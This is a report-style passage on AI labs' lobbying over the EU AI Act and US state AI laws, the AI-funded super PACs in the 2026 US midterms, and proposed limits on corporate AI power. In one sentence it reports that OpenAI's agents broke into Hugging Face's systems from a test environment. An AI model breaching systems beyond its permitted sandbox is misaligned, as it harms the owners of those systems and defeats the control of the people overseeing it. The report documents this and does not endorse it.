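| Law or measure | What companies asked for | What happened | Who else wanted it | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk label | OpenAI: keep general-purpose models out | Legislators dropped the blanket label | Microsoft, Google, member states | Partial |
| EU AI Act, foundation models | Mistral and Aleph Alpha: regulate uses, not models | Lighter duties, but binding and with fines | France, Germany, Italy | Partial |
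| EU code of practice | Meta: less demanding rules | Drafts became lighter; Meta still refused to sign | Other developers | Partial |
| EU Omnibus | European firms, including Mistral: a two-year pause | 16 months for most high-risk uses, nothing for general-purpose models | Some member states, Washington | Partial |
| California SB 1047, amendments | Anthropic: no new agency, fewer penalties before harm | Legislators made several of the changes | Other technology firms | Strong |
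| California SB 1047, veto | OpenAI, Google and Meta: reject it | Vetoed | Pelosi, some researchers | Partial |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI: accept federal or EU compliance; trade groups: reject it | Passed without audits and with a narrow federal option | The governor wanted a lighter law than SB 1047 | Partial |
| New York RAISE Act | Industry groups: reject or narrow it | Passed, then became lighter | Hochul | Partial |
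| Colorado AI Act | xAI: strike it down | Legislators replaced it with a lighter law | Polis, the Justice Department | Partial |
| Connecticut SB 5 | CCIA: veto it | Signed | None documented | None |
| Utah HB 286 | No documented request from a lab | Died in the state Senate | The White House | None |
| Federal preemption | Google, OpenAI and trade groups: one national law | No statute; executive measures against state laws | The administration, many Republicans | None on statute; partial on executive action |
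| White House Accord | No documented request | Voluntary controls without penalties | The administration | None |

Whether the laws moved in the companies' direction depends on the starting point. Most are lighter than their early drafts, usually in ways that at least one lab had requested. But none of these governments had a law on frontier models in 2021, and the labs now have binding duties in the EU and California, with New York's about to begin. Companies have been better at softening laws than at stopping them, and their boldest request, the ten-year ban on state laws, received only one vote in the Senate.

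The labs also disagreed about SB 1047, the code of practice and the ban on state laws, so a government that gave one lab what it wanted often disappointed another. The only strong case of a lab influencing a law involves one that offered its support in return for particular changes. A company that might endorse a difficult bill is more useful to a legislator than one that will oppose any version, so labs that accept some regulation may have more say over what the bill contains.

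## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI executives and investors also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Two networks of super PACs, one seeking lighter AI regulation and the other stricter, backed candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give directly to candidates. Both networks claimed success in November.

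### What the networks wanted

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025. It supports a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a campaign-money tracker run by the writer Molly White, a lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The network copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Late in the campaign, it added Building the Future, a committee for candidates who favoured data centres.

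Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network, which has an arm for each party. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was funding a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards".

Although the networks fight each other, both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They differ most over federal preemption of state laws.

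### Whose money it was

OpenAI is not among Leading the Future's listed donors, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The other large donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The filing shows that the first $25 million came from the firm's management company, which attributed half to each man. Transformer's *Andreessen Horowitz*, a page of another campaign-finance tracker, nevertheless lists the donations as personal money and warns that they may not reflect the firm's views. The distinction matters little because the founders control the firm.

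Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. It announced the gift in February 2026 and had given no more by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Dario Amodei and five other employees gave about $3.2 million of their own money, including $1 million from Amodei. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists these personal gifts under the company's name, so readers could mistake them for corporate donations.

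Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit could spend Anthropic's money on general advocacy and other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action says it raised $80 million, but the law does not require it to name its donors, and most of the others are unknown. By the end of September, it had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million that the network's two party arms had raised.

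### How much they spent

Bloomberg's post-election count, carried by NDTV Profit, was at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure comes from the group itself. FEC records show much lower totals for independent expenditures, which are payments for advertising and other campaigning for or against a candidate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
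|---|---|---|
| Total in Bloomberg's report | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Federal independent expenditures | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores in New York | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The gap for Leading the Future is probably there because the sources count different spending. The network raised about $75 million and had just over $20 million left, so it must have spent about $55 million in total, including on staff and state elections. Its ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, cost over $2 million and would not appear in the federal total.

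The gap for Public First is about $37 million and harder to explain. The lower figure is the sum of the expenditures listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), which cover the Democratic and Republican arms. The network also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The nonprofit may have spent much of the rest on issue advertising, but this cannot be confirmed from federal records.

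Even the better-documented spending is partly hard to trace. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were routing nearly all their payments through shell companies, which would hide who ultimately received the money.

Both networks were small beside the largest donors. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election and Fairshake spent $166 million.

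### Why a win rate misleads

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races. That share could reach 90% if they win both uncalled races, one of which is for the Senate in Mississippi. Public First's candidates won 59% of theirs. These figures would measure the networks' influence only if all the candidates had started with similar chances.

Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 25% chance. About 41 of the 48 would win even if its advertising persuaded nobody.

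White's *Election results* separates safe seats from competitive ones, which are races that forecasters rate a toss-up or say lean towards one party. This distinction makes the clearest difference for Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

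In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reports that the side backed by the AI and crypto industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive November races that news organisations called. These combined figures are less useful for judging the AI labs, because more than $64 million of the losing money came from crypto groups in one Senate race, in Ohio.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. It appeared five days before the vote, so it missed the last of the spending. The final share may have been nearer a tenth, but the networks still avoided most of the races that would decide control of Congress.

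When Leading the Future took a risk, it usually lost. It backed Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Laurie Buckhout for the House in North Carolina, and Aaron Flint in Montana. All three were defeated, though Flint's race was still too close to call the day after the election. Public First helped Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, win a Republican-held seat, but Rhett Marques, whom it had backed in an Alabama primary, lost in November.

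Although the two networks avoided contested general elections, their money may still have affected who went to Congress, because the party primary usually decides that in a safe seat. They put $50.7 million into primaries, most of it where the result was in doubt. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary in March with $1.6 million from Public First. The money may have helped her win that primary, though her victory in November was never in much doubt. A fair test of the spending would therefore count primary and general election results separately.

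Spending in primaries often failed too. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million in the Illinois Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*).

Many of the ads barely mentioned AI, so even a victory in a close race may not show what voters thought of AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The closest the ad came to AI was a mention of his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Voters who chose Gober after seeing it had not endorsed a national AI framework, although he might still feel grateful to the ad's funders.

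### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future tried to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him. Other groups also supported him, including You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded. Fortune (2026) put total spending by the super PACs supporting Bores at $19 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

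Although the labs' leaders were divided, employees from several labs donated to Bores. Before the vote, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* counted $186,000 in donations to him from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from people at Google and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the campaign against Bores.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after his victory he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future therefore defeated the author of the RAISE Act but did not get a congressman who disagreed with him about regulation.

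It is unclear from one election whether Leading the Future's money caused Bores's defeat. Bores had more super PAC money behind him than against him, and a critic of the network argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash against its attacks had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. If so, he might have done worse had the network ignored him. But the attacks may instead have cost him just enough votes to lose. The network did not claim credit in its statement afterwards.

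Public First also missed its goal. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that its backers had wanted to be able to say they elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the race. Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

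### Do lawmakers give way out of fear?

A super PAC can also influence politicians it never attacks if they drop AI bills for fear of becoming its next target. A week before the New York vote, Alex Bores said on his page at The Nation (*Alex Bores*, 2026) that his race would signal to every other politician whether anyone could restrain AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out".

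The risk that AI money poses to a legislator depends on how likely she is to become a target and how much an attack would reduce her chance of winning. Suppose one in 50 sponsors of AI bills becomes a target, and an attack cuts a candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The average sponsor's chance of winning then falls by 0.4 points. That is very little, but it could still make her drop a bill that her voters don't care about.

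Leading the Future has given legislators only one example to fear. It spent about $8.2 million against Bores, nearly all of its federal attack spending, and used the rest of its money to support candidates. The attack also brought Bores $19 million in help, so a legislator in his position might expect to gain allies as well as enemies.

To test for deterrence, researchers could compare legislators who planned to run for Congress, and so had to worry about federal super PACs, with colleagues who did not. If the first group began sponsoring fewer or weaker AI bills after August 2025 and the second did not, fear would be a plausible reason. Emails or testimony that mentioned the super PAC when a bill was dropped would be stronger evidence.

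Only a handful of cases are public, and most are evidence against deterrence. Lasher adopted Bores' agenda after seeing what happened to him. Wiener and Rutinel, who had written state AI laws, both won seats in the House. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after defying the White House over his AI transparency bill. Candidates who accepted Leading the Future's help did not always adopt its views. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom the network backed with $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails". But these cases may not be typical, because politicians can drop a bill without saying so publicly.

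Graham's defeat has become the most popular example of the industry's weakness. According to the latest filings, Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million to help her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The result shows that AI money could not save a struggling ally, but it is weaker evidence about deterrence, which depends on whether the industry can hurt an opponent by spending against them.

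### What the voters thought

Given how voters view AI, a legislator who drops an AI bill may lose more votes than a super PAC could take from her. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites other exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending.

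The polls don't show which rules voters want. The 56% figure combines AI with data centres, and someone worried about how much electricity data centres use may have no opinion on safety testing for models. People also tend to call many issues important when a pollster asks about each one.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, interprets this partly as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. Republicans in general did badly, including those who took AI money. Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A national swing against the president's party is a simpler explanation, although anger about data centres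 may have added to the losses.

The industry can still block federal bills despite the swing. An early estimate in CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* gave Democrats at least 54 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election. The network therefore needs only a modest number of senators to stop a strict federal law, and it says it will spend again in 2028. But a federal override of state laws would also need 60 votes, so if the network can only block bills, the laws in California and New York will stay in force.

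## Is this power legitimate, and what could limit it?

A company can win a political fight legally and still leave the people affected with no way to hold it accountable. Voters can remove a senator who blocks an AI bill, but not the executive whose money helped her win.

### Who the executives answer to

Mukunda argues in ThePrint that the heads of AI companies represent themselves and their investors, so whatever power they gain over public decisions comes at the expense of elected officials. His claim that all power is zero-sum is too broad, but it holds for any single decision. For example, if a lab alone decides whether to release a dangerous model, the legislature has no say.

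Some executives answer to more than investors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the company has public-interest obligations that its competitors don't face, according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general, an elected official, has confirmed an investigation into the company. The foundation received about 26% of the equity when OpenAI changed its legal form, and no independent appraiser confirmed that this was fair value for the charity's assets, so a court or regulator could make the company hand over more. But charity law only protects the foundation's assets and purpose, and doesn't give people in other countries, such as Germany or Kenya, a say over what OpenAI releases.

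A former UNESCO official argues in The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks* that no other industry lets companies judge their own products' risks and decide alone whether to sell them. That overstates the contrast, since American carmakers certify their own cars, but they do so against federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall. The AI labs face no comparable federal standard, so they set their own standards and judge whether they have met them.

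### Losing the option to stop

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. His plan starts with a cap on the computing power used to train a model. States would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that weakens the cap, and let rival states verify these measures.

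The cap works only while a dangerous model needs a large cluster. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today, at the slowest of these rates it would take about 1,200 in four years, which inspectors might still find. At the fastest, it would take 28 in two years, few enough to fit in an ordinary office.

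Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, but that corporate influence is reversible. Corporate influence matters in his scheme because it worsens two other problems, society's dependence on AI and states' refusal to accept inspections.

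The argument is therefore only partly about companies, which matter to it because they can delay regulation. A lab that successfully lobbies to delay a rule for three years may lose the next vote, but the government cannot reverse the fall in training costs or the spread of chips in the meantime.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, so he advises governments to act early. Taken alone, that advice would justify any restriction at any time, so his argument depends heavily on his claim that the first steps, such as tracking chips, would cost relatively little. Another of those steps is to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers towards cloud services, because a few large data centres are easier to watch. This would also strengthen Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own many of those data centres.

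### Companies as a check on governments

Governments abuse power too, and a company outside state control can refuse to help them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, whereas a state laboratory would probably have had to obey.

Anthropic's refusal is easy to defend because it left the government free to buy elsewhere, but for the same reason it stopped very little. If every capable lab had refused, the check would have worked, and a few executives would have overruled an elected government on military policy. The public doesn't choose those executives, and whether their intervention would be welcome depends on what they refuse. Their objections are also selective, since American forces reportedly used Anthropic's systems in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to ThePrint.

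Several competing firms may also be safer than one state programme, because no single owner could then use AI against everyone else. Altman wrote in September that neither one country nor one lab should accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Mukunda, however, argues that the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly, and that if none does, they will compete for power with one another as well as with the state.

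Competition limits what one lab can impose, but it also gives every lab a reason to hurry. A single American programme would still have that reason, because it would be racing China. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that states often rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them because strong companies add to national power. If so, officials who see AI as a contest between countries may do a poor job of limiting corporate power.

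### What it costs to ask for rules

Executives themselves say that governments should decide. Besides his plea to the G7 leaders (*Governments Must Lead on AI Governance Instead of Ceding Responsibilities*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Altman wrote in the *Financial Times* that citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI's *Our principles* likewise calls for democratic decisions about AI.

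OpenAI gives up nothing by making such statements, because no government can hold it to them. In September Altman also told a San Francisco conference that companies like his could essentially regulate themselves and that the world had to trust them, according to 444's *Az OpenAI vezetője szerint igazuk van azoknak, akik félnek a mesterséges intelligenciától* (2026), which relayed a BBC report. The same week he welcomed a federal framework but said that labs need not wait for one. These positions are compatible if self-regulation is temporary, but legislators have less reason to act if it seems to work.

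The actions of OpenAI and its leaders are a better test. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed to Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, which OpenAI's president helped fund. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, alleged that OpenAI had used intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 and had used its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext for targeting critics. Calvin opposes the company, so his allegations need evidence beyond his own word.

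The labs have made two offers that could cost them money, but neither would let a government overrule them. Anthropic has committed in writing to admitting outside auditors and OpenAI has promised to do the same, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). An auditor free to publish bad findings could cost a lab sales. OpenAI has also proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in the autumn. But in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the gift would lead investors to expect government contracts for OpenAI, in which case it might pay for itself.

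### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants them to begin with a pause on advanced AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a law by 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills from the old Congress lapse when it ends, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. Most would then need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* rates bipartisan measures on children's safety and chip exports as the most likely to pass.

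| Limit | Leverage it would reduce | Who would gain power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of lobbying and meetings | Private access to officials | The press and opponents | Not among the leading AI proposals |
| Competition law | A state's lack of other suppliers | Rival firms and customers | Existing law applies; hearings expected |
| Public computing and models | A state's inability to build its own | Researchers and agencies | Under way on a small scale |
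| Collective action by employees | Executives' freedom to act | Employees | Needs no law; whistleblower protection proposed |
| Approval before release | Officials' ignorance of new models | Government | Rival proposals, none enacted |
| Public shareholdings | None if passive; owners' control if voting | Government, if voting | Sanders' bill not enacted; Trump undecided |
| Nationalisation | Nearly all of it at home | Government | Not among the leading AI proposals |

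### Limits that reduce a company's power

Disclosure of lobbying and meetings is the mildest limit. Opponents can't answer a company's claim unless they know about it. After interviewing policy experts, Wei and colleagues recommended stronger transparency and ethics rules, and senior European Commission members already register their meetings. Congress could learn a good deal without a new law, because committee chairs can subpoena documents. Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. A public log, however, may push conversations towards dinners and intermediaries that it doesn't cover.

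Competition law protects a government's choice of suppliers. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that American regulators have already examined Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, and National Law Review expects congressional hearings on competition in early 2027. But competition law could also hinder safety efforts, because labs that agree to slow down together might be breaking it. Amodei wants the government to exempt such agreements. Altman says that labs can start without an exemption, though Infobae, citing *Wired*, reports that OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would be illegal.

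Public computing and models would give a state an alternative if a lab made demands. India subsidises computing for its own developers, and the EU is raising money for "AI factories". In the US, companies are providing much of the money. OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Trump administration's science programme, the Genesis Mission, alongside an expected $100 million of federal money, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). A platform called National Compute is meant to pool 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and give researchers access to it, and has reserved 750 megawatts.

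Researchers may benefit from these gifts, but the state gains little independence from the donors. The $1.1 billion is only about 0.15% of what four technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Taxpayers could fund a fully public alternative, but they would have to keep replacing chips that soon become outdated. Hiring experts is cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative-elect Scott Wiener wants to revive the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, to advise agencies on AI.

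Employees can restrain a company from inside. Reis argues that they have bargaining power because AI talent is scarce. In 2018, Google's staff pressed it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More recently, objections from OpenAI's staff stopped its president's second political donation. Wiener also proposes federal protection for whistleblowers. Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill that would punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems, which would give engineers a strong reason to refuse an order to deploy one.

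Reis acknowledges that staff resistance seems to have lessened in recent years. It could weaken further if AI takes over more of the research, since a company has less need to bargain with people it can replace. Employees, like executives, are unelected, and they might block a use that most voters want.

### Limits that move power to a government

Requiring approval before release would reduce the labs' knowledge advantage, because a company would have to prove its claims before selling a model. The proposals that people describe as requiring approval would give officials quite different powers. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a Commerce Department safety board with access to models before release. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits and enforceable standards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse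 to approve a drug.

Checking a model only when it is released can be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, and Altman has conceded that the labs' older safety policies focused on finished models and neglected their development. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend even the internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Officials could abuse either power, for example by holding back a model from a company that has criticised the president.

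Public shareholdings do not necessarily reduce a lab's leverage. A small non-voting stake, which Kalash favours, gives the public some of the profit but leaves the executives in charge. Sanders wants the public to have control as well. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions. The government would also get equal representation on each board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

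Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, about $350 billion or roughly $1,000 per American. For the fund to be that large, the companies would have to be worth almost $14 trillion together, so much of it would have to come from giants such as Alphabet. He says the public could not lose money in a crash because it would pay nothing for the shares, but the annual payments would presumably shrink with the fund.

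TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing when he introduced it in June. El-Sayed supports a 50% stake, but the bill would still need 60 Senate votes. Trump may not wait for Congress. Asked whether the government could take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His administration has announced 43 deals for shares or warrants in other companies, and analysts say the legal authority for some of the deal structures is untested, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over its Intel stake argue that Congress must authorise such ownership.

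A public stake gives the state an interest in the company's profits. If OpenAI were worth $1.4 trillion and a safety order cut its value by a tenth, a 5% public stake would lose $7 billion and a 50% stake would lose $70 billion. A government facing such a loss might hesitate to issue the order. It might also favour the company over rivals. Mallaby, citing the *New York Times*, says that after Washington bought about 10% of Intel, the commerce secretary asked other technology leaders to consider Intel's chips.

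Nationalisation would end most of a lab's leverage over its own government, because the government would own the model. Other countries would then depend on Washington instead of a company. Full state ownership would also remove the company's ability to refuse. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, nobody could have sued the Pentagon over Claude on the company's behalf. The American debate is mostly about partial ownership, though Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders' plan and warned against nationalisation. Amodei has said he would accept some joint governance by democratic governments, which need not involve ownership. Kalash thinks that nationalisation usually happens gradually, through equity stakes, reliance on public contracts and export controls.

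### Who would check the government

Congress could limit any power to approve or suspend models by requiring published criteria, a deadline for each decision and prompt review by a court that can see classified evidence. It could also make emergency orders expire unless a judge renews them. Anthropic had a court's protection in its dispute with the Pentagon, but not when it received the June export order.

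Kalash proposes holding shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that buy or regulate AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any board seats would go to independent trustees. Companies would get no immunity from competition or liability law, no preference in public contracts and no automatic rescue. These rules would protect the companies from political interference, but the public would give up the control that Sanders wants it to have. Sanders's proposed commission would have that control, but a president and a friendly Senate could fill the commission with allies.

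A nationalised lab would be the hardest to check. Courts and voters would still constrain the government that owned it, but secrecy would hide much of its military work from them. Congress could keep an outside check by leaving private competitors in business, so that an engineer who refused an order at the state's lab could work elsewhere.
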